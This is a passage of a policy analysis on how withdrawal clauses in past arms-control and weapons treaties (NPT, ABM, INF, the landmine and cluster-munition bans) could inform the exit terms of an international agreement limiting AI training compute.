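North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT, and its case exposed several gaps in Article X. In 1993, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported. They asked to visit other sites nearby, but North Korea refused. In March it gave notice of withdrawal, citing a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the inspectors' alleged bias.

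North Korea suspended its withdrawal notice in June 1993, during talks with the United States, one day before the notice would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. It claimed that it had already served all but one day of the three-month notice period in 1993 and so did not need to give notice again.

Article X has no rule on whether a state can pause its notice period and later resume it. Bunn and Timerbaev reject North Korea's calculation, but they point out that far more than three months have passed since 2003. Even if the single day was too short, the announcement could have served as a new notice that took effect in April 2003.

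North Korea's reasons were also weak. Bunn and Timerbaev note that similar exercises had taken place many times without causing a withdrawal, and that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. In 2003 North Korea also complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a pre-emptive strike. But if it was relying on its earlier notice, it was limited to the reasons given there, which did not include these complaints.

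Nobody ruled on any of this. In 1993 China would not support an order against North Korea, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit inspectors, and it refused. In 2003 China and Russia preferred negotiations, but that February the IAEA's board declared North Korea in further breach of its inspection agreement and reported the case to the Council, according to *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011).

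The NPT's members never agreed on a statement about North Korea's withdrawal. At their 2003 meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that the delegates would not have to decide whether the country was still a member. DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) reports that governments generally treat North Korea as having left, although some UN documents still describe its status as uncertain.

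A suspended notice would do more damage in an AI agreement with a long notice period. Under a twelve-month rule, a member could give notice, suspend it on the last day, and from then on be able to leave with one day's warning, while the other members still believed they had a year's. The text should therefore let a state cancel its notice but not suspend it, and any later notice should run for the full period.

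The withdrawal clause should also address inspections during the notice period. North Korea did not offer to admit inspectors during its three-month notice period in 1993. An AI agreement could pause the notice period on any day the departing state keeps inspectors out. A state that refused all inspections could then never lawfully withdraw.

### Proposals to make withdrawal harder

After 2003, several governments proposed ways to tighten the withdrawal rules without amending the treaty. The proposals, which Bunn and Timerbaev collected, concerned the Security Council, responsibility for earlier violations, and the equipment a state had acquired as a member.

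A panel of former leaders and officials, appointed by the UN Secretary-General, proposed that every notice of withdrawal trigger an immediate check on whether the state had complied with the treaty. The United States wanted the Council to meet promptly after any notice. The European Union wanted members to affirm that a withdrawal could threaten international peace, which would make measures under the UN Charter possible.

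The panel, Japan and the United States also wanted a state to remain responsible for violations it committed before it left. The EU proposed that nuclear equipment acquired for peaceful purposes stay under inspection after a withdrawal. The departing state would have to stop using any such equipment it had received from abroad, and inspectors would supervise the equipment's dismantling or return. Japan urged suppliers to secure a right to demand such equipment back.

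The 2005 review conference reached no agreement on substance, so it adopted none of these proposals, and Article X has still not changed. Four years later, the Security Council took up some of them in Resolution 1887. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, affirmed that states remain responsible for earlier violations, and encouraged suppliers to make the return of equipment a condition of export.

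These proposals would work unevenly for AI. The United States and China each have a veto in the Security Council, as do Britain, France and Russia. A Council review could therefore restrain Canada or the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China, whose departure would matter most.

A rule that holds a withdrawing member responsible for earlier violations suits AI better. Suppose a member secretly trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and gives notice a week later. Without such a rule, it might claim that withdrawing frees it to keep the model. Under the general law of treaties, withdrawal does not erase obligations that arose earlier, but an AI agreement should also specify the remedy. The useful remedy is to delete the model's weights or hand them over, since a fine would leave the member with the model.

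A duty to return equipment would burden China more than the United States. China would have to give up its imported Nvidia chips but could keep those made by Huawei. The United States would have few foreign-designed AI chips to return, although most of its own are made in Taiwan. A duty to disable all large clusters, wherever their chips came from, would be more even-handed.

No such duty can recover knowledge. Soviet institutes began training North Korean nuclear engineers in the 1950s, and Moscow supplied a research reactor in the 1960s. North Korea later learned to mine uranium and build its own reactors. A state that leaves an AI agreement would likewise keep its researchers and what they had learned in joint projects.

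### Iran's unused threat

Iran has threatened many times to leave the NPT but has not given notice of withdrawal. *Iran mulls NPT exit as lawmakers draft new bill, says foreign ministry* (The Express Tribune, 2025) reported in June that members of parliament were preparing a withdrawal bill. A parliamentary committee drafted one that September, after UN sanctions returned, but parliament had not scheduled it for debate, according to *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal* (Adnkronos, 2025). On 28 March 2026, another member introduced a bill that combined withdrawal with new agreements on peaceful nuclear technology with partner countries, according to *Iran Threatens to Withdraw from the NPT* (Arms Control Association).

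By the end of October, members of Iran's parliament had registered ten proposals to withdraw from the NPT, according to an Al Jazeera report relayed in UA.News' *Iran registers 10 proposals to withdraw from NPT*. In mid-November they debated withdrawal and a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* quotes the head of the parliament's security committee, Ebrahim Azizi, as saying that parliament could pass a law urgently once the state's leadership had decided to leave. The outlet's Russian edition reported that the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said there was no such decision and Iran would meet its obligations while it remained a member. That was still the position in late November 2026.

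One lawmaker called withdrawal the best response to American economic pressure. On its own, that pressure would be a doubtful ground for withdrawal under Article X, because it may have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. The American and Israeli strikes on several of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 would be a much stronger ground.

Analysts interviewed by DW think Iran gains more from threatening to leave the treaty than it would from leaving. Since July 2025 an Iranian law has suspended inspectors' access to the country, and the IAEA has been unable to verify the location of much of Iran's 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. While Iran stays in the treaty, other governments have to guess at its intentions. A notice of withdrawal would look like a decision to build a bomb. It would also start a three-month period in which Israel or the United States might attack, and it could complicate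 Russia's work at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

A member of an AI agreement could use the same tactics, restricting inspections, demanding concessions and threatening to leave while keeping the benefits of membership. A long notice period makes this more attractive, because a state that announced its departure would face a year of pressure that it could avoid by violating the agreement secretly. The agreement therefore needs a penalty for obstructing inspectors, such as cutting off the state's supply of new chips, that applies whether or not the state has given notice.

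### Two designs for an AI agreement

The MIRI draft lasts indefinitely and allows withdrawal on the NPT's grounds. During the twelve months' notice, the departing state must help the coalition ensure that the state cannot train or use dangerous AI systems after it leaves. It must move all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment abroad to a place the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. *Article XV*, an online version of the draft, puts a single international agency in charge of this. In the paper by Scher and colleagues, the members of the Executive Council also take part in the oversight.

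Suppose a member state with 100,000 H100s leaves because an outsider has overtaken it. Before it gave notice, its chips could have completed a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, at 40 percent of their peak speed. After it leaves, the largest single cluster exempt from the duty to surrender hardware has 16 H100s, which would need about five years for the same run. The state might hope to link many small clusters together, but then the coalition could not certify that the state was unable to train above the threshold.

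If the state later rebuilt its computing capacity and moved towards superintelligence, the remaining members could still use force against it (the draft calls this "protective actions"), as they could against any other outsider. The clause therefore lets a state leave the treaty but not resume development. A government that wants to catch up with an outsider would end its notice period with less computing power than it had as a member. It would do better to stay and press the coalition to stop the outsider, or to break the agreement openly and keep its chips.

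Scher and colleagues intended this, because they fear that if one country left to race towards superintelligence, others would follow. They cite North Korea as evidence that sanctions alone may not deter a determined state. They acknowledge that their conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties. They also list stronger barriers that they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and a licensing system in which chips stop working unless several states keep approving them. Either would make withdrawal even less useful against an outsider, because a rival could disable the departing state's hardware on the first day.

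The draft is also hard to apply to the states that matter most. If the United States gave notice, American chip factories would have to surrender their machines under the supervision of a Council on which China holds one of the two original seats. The withdrawal article does not specify whether the departing state could still vote on where the machines go.

One co-author of MIRI's draft admits to having little confidence in its withdrawal terms, for lack of expertise, and expects governments to negotiate them at length. The co-author thinks the wider situation matters more than the clause. If leaders are alarmed enough to sign, the co-author argues, members will have supervised chips on which to run existing models and outsiders will struggle to get any, so withdrawal would be unattractive whatever the notice period. This is plausible for a small country that imports its chips, but less convincing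 for the United States or China, which could each hope to keep a large AI industry going alone.

Finke's proposal is much more permissive. His agreement would last five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Until then, a member could leave because of extraordinary events on four months' notice, a period he based on how quickly an outsider could build a data centre. A departing member would not have to give up its chips, so withdrawal would free it to respond.

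The fixed term gives members a second way out. A member that dislikes the limits can wait for the fifth year and refuse an extension, without claiming an emergency. Finke warns that if developers expect the agreement to lapse on a fixed date, they will spend its last months preparing to train larger models. The withdrawal clause is useless in the last four months, because a notice given then would take effect only after the agreement had ended.

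Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He points to disputes over withdrawals from the NPT and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and to the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The Washington treaty is an odd model for an agreement with no exit, since any member could end it on two years' notice after a minimum term, as Japan did. An outsider's prospects may also change after signing, because a state that looks incapable in the first year may have stolen a leading model by the third.

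Drafters could combine the two designs by making the consequences depend on the reason for leaving. A member that leaves after experts certify an outsider's advance could keep its chips if inspectors stay, while a member that leaves for any other reason would have to give them up. But the certification would become extremely valuable, and members would put heavy pressure on the experts who grant it.

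### If the treaty has no withdrawal clause

When a treaty has no provision on withdrawal, the rules come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, whose main provisions Finke quotes. Under Article 54, a state can leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the other members consent. In an AI agreement between rivals, the others are unlikely to consent when a state most wants to leave.

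Article 56 covers treaties that have no provision on ending or leaving them. A state may withdraw from such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies that right. The state must give at least twelve months' notice, so leaving takes longer than it does under the NPT.

North Korea tested this rule as well. In 1997 it announced that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty without a withdrawal clause. The UN Secretary-General replied that it could not leave unless all the other parties agreed. North Korea later resumed its reports under the covenant.

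A government could argue that an AI agreement without a withdrawal clause still implies a right to withdraw by its nature, because arms control treaties almost always permit withdrawal. Opponents would answer that the negotiators knew this and left the clause out on purpose. If the negotiators had followed Finke's advice and omitted the clause because no capable outsider existed, the records of the negotiations would support the opponents.

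That leaves Article 62, on a fundamental change of circumstances. A state may rely on a change only if it is fundamental, the parties did not foresee it, the earlier circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state that meets all these conditions may suspend the treaty instead of leaving it. Finke thinks the conditions could be met if an outsider gained a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members.

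Finke's example would have the most trouble meeting the requirement that the parties did not foresee the change. The MIRI draft encourages members to help detect dangerous AI activities in countries outside the agreement and authorizes action against those countries. A government that had signed those articles could hardly claim that it never foresaw an outsider's advance. Finke's own proposal has the same weakness, because it includes a withdrawal clause in case a capable outsider exists.

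A member could reply that it foresaw competition from outsiders, but not a leap as large as a method that needs a thousandth of the usual computation. A court might accept this, though the International Court of Justice has been strict. In 1997 it rejected Hungary's attempt to use the rule to escape a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube. The court held that new environmental knowledge was not completely unforeseen, and noted that the treaty contained articles for adapting to change. A court would likely reason the same way about an AI agreement with a procedure for adjusting its thresholds.

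The other conditions are also hard to meet. To prove that the members' lead was an essential basis of its consent, a state would want the preamble to mention the lead, but that would also suggest that the members had considered losing it. And although the outsider's advance makes compliance more dangerous, it doesn't change what a member must do, which is keep its training runs below 10²⁴ FLOP.

Even a state with a good case under Article 62 could not withdraw immediately. The Vienna Convention requires it to notify the other parties and, unless the matter is especially urgent, give them at least three months to object. If any party objects, the states have to seek a settlement. Article 62 is therefore a poor substitute for a written withdrawal clause, and it becomes weaker the more openly an agreement discusses outsiders. Drafters who describe the danger in detail, as MIRI does, have to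 include such a clause if they want members to be able to withdraw for that reason.

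## What members of past treaties did when outsiders armed

Governments have rarely used a withdrawal clause because of an outsider. The United States left missile treaties in 2002 and 2019 at least partly for that reason, and neighbours of Russia left two humanitarian weapons bans in 2025 and 2026. Many other states stayed in the NPT while a nearby outsider built nuclear weapons.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 2002

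The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Without such defenses to overcome, neither side needed extra missiles. A 1974 amendment limited each country to 100 interceptors at a single site.

Washington later worried about smaller states outside the ABM Treaty, above all North Korea, which fired a rocket over Japan in August 1998. In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed changing the treaty so that the United States could place 100 interceptors in Alaska, but Russia refused. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, which has the same "extraordinary events" test as the NPT.

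In its notes, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, the United States did not name any outsider. It wrote that states and non-state groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some had recently shown they were willing to use them against the United States, and that a number of states were developing long-range missiles. There was little evidence that a missile threat already existed. The September 11 attacks, which Bush mentioned in his speech, showed that terrorists were willing to kill thousands of Americans, but they had used airliners. North Korea did not test an intercontinental-range missile until July 2017, more than fifteen years later.

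Article XV required that events "have jeopardized" supreme interests, and the United States applied those words to weapons that others were still developing. Russia did not contest this. In *Russian President Vladimir Putin’s response to the U.S. decision to withdraw*, Putin (2001) acknowledged the right to leave, called the decision a mistake and said that it did not threaten Russia's security. A member that withdrew from an AI agreement because of a data centre under construction could cite this precedent, although one undisputed case does not settle the law.

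The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty led Russia to withdraw from START II, a treaty on nuclear arms. When the Russian parliament approved START II in April 2000, it listed an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty among the "extraordinary events" that would entitle Russia to leave (Russian Life, *U.S. Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty*, 2000). The United States withdrew anyway, and on 14 June 2002, the day after its withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that START II no longer bound it. The loss was limited, because START II had never entered into force and the two countries' presidents had signed a looser treaty on warheads three weeks earlier.

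The ABM limits disappeared because a treaty between two rivals ends when one of them leaves. By 2017 the United States had only 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to protect its territory, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site. The treaty's limit on numbers was less of an obstacle than its rules on where interceptors could stand and what they could defend. A narrow exception for small arsenals might therefore have covered this system. It would not have covered the ship-based defences against long-range missiles that the Bush administration also wanted to develop, so Russia had some reason to suspect that the United States would later want further exceptions. In 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal.

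### The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 2019

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined, and it built a large force of such missiles. In 2017 Admiral Harry Harris, then the American commander in the Pacific, told Congress that about 95 percent of China's land-based missile force would violate the treaty if China were a member.

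From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with a new cruise missile, which Russia denied. When Trump announced in October 2018 that he would leave the treaty, he complained about both Russia and China, but the formal US case for leaving concerned only Russia. In December the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and NATO allies supported the accusation. On 2 February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave six months' notice, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

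A state may suspend a treaty in response to a serious breach, so by accusing Russia of one, the United States could claim to be free of the limits at once. It could not make that claim about China, which had broken no promise. The accusation against Russia was also easier to defend to allies. The case therefore cannot show whether China's missiles alone would have led the United States to leave. Critics of the China argument pointed out that the treaty did not restrict missiles on ships and aircraft, which the United States already had in Asia. Supporters replied that launchers on trucks are cheaper and harder to find.

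Russia suspended the treaty in response. It promised not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did, but dropped that promise in August 2025. China, the outsider, refused to join talks on a treaty among all three powers, so the US exit freed the United States without limiting China.

The American military flight-tested a ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after the treaty ended, because it had begun preparing earlier. But it didn't bring a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines, where the army used it in exercises, until April 2024. This was partly because it was hard to find a host, as Australia and South Korea had ruled themselves out in 2019. A member released from an AI agreement would not need an ally's territory, so it could probably respond much sooner if it had kept its chips and staff.

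### Russia's neighbours and the bans on mines and cluster munitions

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode kill civilians for years. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans them. Russia never joined it and used them heavily in Ukraine. Lithuania then became the first member to withdraw, arguing that it could not deny itself weapons that a likely attacker used. Its parliament voted to leave in July 2024, the government gave notice on 6 September, and the exit took effect six months later. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined, so they did not have to decide whether to leave.

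All five states did belong to the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines. Its withdrawal clause is looser than the NPT's. A state must fully explain its reasons for leaving, but they need not involve extraordinary events. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, unless the state is at war then, in which case it remains bound until the war ends.

| State | Public announcement | Notice | Exit took effect |
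|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 1 April 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 18 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Russia was already an outsider with landmines when all five joined, but its conduct later changed. In the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025), the Latvian government dates the change to the full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022. The Lithuanian notice, in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), adds that Russia had used mines extensively in Ukraine, although Ukraine was a member. Poland expressed the fear of outsiders most directly, writing in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that it believed hostile states could exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Finland, in the United Nations' *Finland* (2025), wrote only of a worse security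 situation and did not mention Russia.

#### Did one exit prompt the next?

The first four states acted together, although the dates make it look as if each followed another. In the Polish Ministry of National Defence's March *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian and Polish Ministers of Defence*, the ministers unanimously recommended withdrawal. The three Baltic states later gave notice on the same day. Poland's minister had signed the same statement, so its later notice reflects its own procedure.

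Finland is the only country that may have been imitating the others. Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa Treaty on anti-personnel mines* reported that its government took two more weeks to consider the question. Finland had been studying the military case for mines since the previous year, so it may well have left anyway, though its neighbours' announcement made leaving politically easier. Lithuania's earlier exit from the cluster munitions convention may also have helped, as it took effect only twelve days before the joint statement. Russia was still the common cause. Several members of an AI agreement could likewise prepare to leave together after one alarming advance, so that the others receive all the notices within weeks.

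#### How the other members reacted

The remaining members of the Mine Ban Treaty protested the departures but imposed no penalty. In *Statement by the 22MSP President*, Ichikawa (2025) expressed deep regret on behalf of the convention's presidency. At their December 2025 meeting, the members recorded their "regret" and called the departures a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this was too weak, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

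The convention's limits survived the departures. It had 166 members before them, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) confirms that it now has 162, including Lebanon, which has joined since. But among the countries that left, Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, starting this year, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

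New mines in Myanmar and the return of refugees to contaminated land in Syria explain much of the rise in casualties to at least 6,929 in 2025. Neither country is a member, and the first departures took effect only in the last days of that year, so the departures should not be blamed for the increase.

#### The member that could not leave

Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, but could not lawfully do so because a withdrawal could not take effect during the war. It told the UN that it would suspend the convention from 17 July 2025 under the general law of treaties. The other members replied that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation". Human Rights Watch, which helped found the campaign for the ban, reports that Ukraine has since acquired, produced and used new mines, including some delivered by drone.

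The wartime rule thus failed to keep Ukraine within the limits, but it denied Ukraine a legal excuse and let the members insist that the ban still applied. The rule may also have encouraged the others to withdraw early, because a government that fears an invasion has to complete its withdrawal while it is still at peace. An AI agreement that barred withdrawal during a declared emergency would give members the same reason to leave at the first sign of one.

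### Members that stayed in the NPT

India and Pakistan, both outsiders to the NPT, tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. No member withdrew in response, and Brazil joined that September. This is weaker evidence of restraint than it seems, because few members had both a reason to respond to the tests and the means to do it. The states with the most to fear from India's bomb were Pakistan, itself an outsider, and China, which the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

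Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but most analysts believe it has had them since the late 1960s. Egypt still ratified the NPT in 1981 and has remained a member. It used its membership as leverage in 1995, when members had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely. Egypt and other Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Egypt has also refused to join the Chemical Weapons Convention as long as Israel stays out of the NPT.

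Other states in the region stayed in the NPT without keeping to it. Iraq and Libya ran secret nuclear weapons programmes as members, and Syria was very probably building an undeclared reactor when Israel bombed the site in 2007. They had reasons besides Israel; Iraq, for example, fought a long war with Iran in the 1980s. All three would look like loyal members if we counted only withdrawals, and an AI agreement with weak inspections could look equally stable while members secretly broke it.

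Japan and South Korea faced a clearer threat. North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006. Both neighbours had advanced nuclear industries. Japan's foreign minister suggested that the country should at least be free to discuss nuclear weapons, but Prime Minister Shinzo Abe ruled them out. US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice flew to Tokyo and Seoul within about ten days to repeat the American promise to defend them. The UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea, and Japan continued to build missile defences.

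Neither country has left the NPT, even though North Korea has carried out five more tests. But South Korea has used the possibility of leaving to bargain. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said his country might acquire its own nuclear weapons if the threat grew. Three months later the United States agreed to consult Seoul more closely on nuclear planning, and South Korea reaffirmed its commitment to the treaty.

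### Why some left and others stayed

Japan and South Korea are usually thought to have stayed because they believed the United States would use its arsenal to protect them, so they did not need their own bomb. The 2023 bargain suggests that they valued this promise. Egypt had no such protection against Israel and stayed anyway, so a guarantee is not always necessary. It is not always enough either, since all five states that left the landmine ban belong to NATO. Finland left two years after joining the alliance, when it was better protected than before.

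A security guarantee probably works only where it can do the job of the forbidden weapon. American nuclear forces can deter a North Korean nuclear attack, but a promise of reinforcements does not slow Russian troops in the first days of an invasion, as the Baltic governments hope mines will. An AI agreement would need a guarantee like the nuclear one. For example, the United States could promise to defend an ally's networks against an outsider's more capable model. But the United States would also have to obey the compute limit, so it might have no better model to use.

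The consequences of leaving differed just as much. South Korea gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear reactors and imports the uranium. If it built a bomb, its suppliers would probably stop deliveries, and its agreement with the United States could require it to return American material and equipment. It would also risk its alliance with the United States. States that left the landmine ban received statements of regret. The United States, which leads their alliance, had never joined the ban, and in December 2025 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered looser rules on American use of mines.

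Norway shows that a member's decision to stay or leave depends on more than costs and guarantees. Like Finland, it borders Russia and belongs to NATO, yet it stayed in the Ottawa Convention. Its government did not want to weaken the stigma attached to mines, and Norway had hosted the conference that adopted the text. Its border with Russia is short and lies in the far north, so mines may also matter less to its defence than to Finland's. This comparison alone can't show how much each reason mattered.

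The threat also grew slowly, which made it easier to wait. North Korea's first nuclear test was small, and it took another eleven years to fly an intercontinental missile. Japan could use that time to build missile defences. It also had a reserve option in its more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of which was held in Britain and France for many years. A state that believes it could respond quickly later has less reason to leave now. But the slow pace does not explain why the two countries stayed once North Korea had a substantial arsenal. By then the guarantee and the consequences of leaving seem to have mattered more.

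Domestic politics complicates the American cases. John Bolton, a longstanding critic of arms control, was a senior State Department official during the ABM withdrawal and national security adviser when Trump announced the INF exit. An administration that already disliked a treaty could use an outsider to justify leaving it. The threat could still be real, but a withdrawal clause that requires only a statement of reasons gives other members no way to distinguish a real threat from a pretext.

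### How often states leave treaties

States occasionally withdraw from treaties. From 1945 to 2004, they ratified multilateral treaties registered with the UN 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, only 191, or 3.5 percent, had lost a member. Many of these exits mattered little politically, as when a ministry dropped an obsolete convention or replaced it with a newer one.

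Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* excludes coordinated departures and counts only cases in which one state left a treaty while others remained bound. It found 572 such exits between 1945 and 2010, against 74,255 ratifications. Security treaties made up about 9 percent of the treaties in the data but only 4 percent of the first exits (9 of 222). *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a dissertation that identified over 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, also finds that states leave security agreements less often than economic or environmental ones. It finds that withdrawals peak during global transitions such as the end of the Cold War. The two studies use different data and definitions, so their rates are not directly comparable.

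These figures are a poor guide to an agreement that depends on two countries. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 1 percent chance of leaving an AI treaty in any year. The chance that at least one has left after twenty years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 percent. Withdrawals at that rate would hardly affect a treaty with 160 members, but they could end this one before researchers have made superintelligence safe. The ABM and INF Treaties, which each depended on two powers, both lasted about thirty years, but they are not a random sample, so the real rate might be higher or lower.

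The records also exclude threats to leave, secret violations, and states that stop complying without giving notice, so they would not include Iraq's programme or South Korea's bargaining.

Schmidt also found that in the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer treaties to which that state already belonged, compared with similar states outside the abandoned treaty. For a typical treaty with 25 members, that means about 339 ratifications instead of 368. States that had not belonged to the abandoned treaty hardly changed their behaviour. The effect was larger for prominent exits, and exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation in other fields. That last result must rest mostly on economic treaties, because the data include only nine first exits from security treaties.

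A loss of this size might restrain a government with little at stake, but probably not one that believes a rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage. Finke adds that reputation matters most if states with and without advanced AI keep gaining from trade with each other, and he is unsure that they will.

### How an AI advantage might differ

The departures from past treaties show how long governments took to act. The table counts from an event that made the outsider's threat hard to ignore, although for the ABM Treaty the choice of event is a judgement. These cases don't give a usable estimate of how likely members are to depart from an AI agreement, because there are only a few, two were decisions by the same country, and the others were responses to the same war.

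| Treaty | Starting event | Time until notice | Notice period |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | North Korean rocket over Japan, August 1998 | 3 years 3 months | 6 months |
| Cluster munitions convention (Lithuania) | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | 2 years 6 months | 6 months |
| Landmine ban (Baltic states) | Invasion of Ukraine, February 2022 | 3 years 4 months | 6 months |

China's missile force grew gradually over two decades, so the INF Treaty has no comparable starting date.

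In each case the decision took at least five times as long as the notice period. On the assumptions used earlier, an outsider that moves chips into an existing building could have an AI model at the limit in six months, long before a government that decided this slowly had given notice. Governments may decide faster if they expect such a race, and Finke thinks their views of AI's risks and benefits will change more quickly than in other fields of policy. But a faster decision leaves less time to check whether the alarm is true.

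The more important difference may be how much an outsider gains by being first. A North Korean bomb did not prevent the United States from retaliating, and Russian mines do not stop Poland from making its own. The threatened states could respond after the outsider had armed, so waiting was dangerous, but its effects could usually be reversed. A lead in AI might be harder to recover from if the outsider can use its models to speed up its research, or to disable the members' networks and data centres while they restart.

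An outsider's lead in AI might also be less decisive. If Chinese developers gain as much from following American laboratories as ChinaTalk estimates, a lead erodes quickly when others can see and copy it. Members that still had their chips and staff could then risk waiting for better evidence, much as Japan did. They would have less to copy if the outsider kept its models secret.

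## Testing whether the clauses reassure or unravel

Past departures are too few to show whether an escape clause would encourage states to join an AI agreement or weaken it from within. Lawyers and political scientists have studied the same problem across thousands of treaties. Most of those treaties deal with trade, human rights or the environment, where leaving is seldom a matter of survival, but the arguments on both sides also apply to AI.

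### How a right to leave can lead states to promise more

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, argues that a state may decline to join a treaty if it expects new circumstances to alter what it gains. She studied one remedy, a treaty that expires on a fixed date. In a random sample of agreements, negotiators used fixed terms more often when the future was more uncertain and when states were more averse to risk. The five-year term in Finke's proposal is such a remedy.

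A right to leave early has a similar effect. Helfer (2005) argues in *Exiting Treaties* that more states will ratify an agreement, and may accept deeper commitments, if they can leave easily when it turns out badly. In an AI agreement, a deeper commitment might be a compute limit of 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 10²⁷.

Rosendorff and Milner, in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, explain escape clauses in trade agreements along the same lines. A government that has promised low tariffs may face unexpectedly strong pressure from an industry at home. An escape clause lets it raise a tariff for a while and then return to the rules. Its partners tolerate this because they want the system to last. A government that uses the clause has to give something up, such as by compensating its partners, or governments would invoke it whenever an industry complained.

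Such a clause would have to calm a fear that is easy to find in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development. They acknowledged that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone. American policymakers have the same worry about China. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that everyone held back.

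Helfer objects that in the standard version of this game states can only cooperate or defect, so leaving a treaty is treated like breaking it, even though states have to announce a withdrawal and try to hide a violation. If a treaty has no usable exit and compliance becomes much more burdensome than expected, he thinks widespread violations may follow. This is a serious argument for a withdrawal clause in an AI agreement, because a notice of withdrawal gives the other members several months' warning, while a secret training run gives them none.

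Omitting a withdrawal clause also does not reliably keep states in. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and eight allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s, although neither body's founding treaty provided for withdrawal. All of them returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation. A few years outside an AI agreement could have far more serious consequences than these absences did.

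### How the same right can loosen the limits

Helfer also sets out the opposite case. States may overuse an exit clause, or threaten to use it, whenever compliance becomes inconvenient. Members that want to stay then have less reason to spend money on complying, if they think their partners may be gone next year.

In an AI agreement, complying means shutting down clusters and letting expert teams disperse. If Washington doubted that Beijing would stay, it might keep a large cluster idle but ready and continue to pay the engineers who could restart it. Inspectors would report the idle cluster, and Beijing would then have evidence that Washington may be planning to leave and would make its own preparations. Neither government would have broken a rule, but each could restart within weeks and would know that the other could too.

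Such doubts can also make the initial agreement shallower. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) presents a model in which uncertainty about future domestic policy leads countries to cooperate but may also lead one of them to renege. More ambitious cooperation changes the likelihood of exit, and the possibility of exit lowers the best initial level of cooperation. In this model, it is never optimal to cooperate fully or to choose a level of cooperation at which nobody would leave.

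This need not contradict Helfer's claim that exit rights allow deeper commitments, because the model assumes a country can renege whatever the treaty provides, while Helfer considers the effect of giving it a lawful way to leave. States that sign an AI agreement will always be able to leave in practice, so drafters can influence only how much a state loses by leaving and how visible its departure is.

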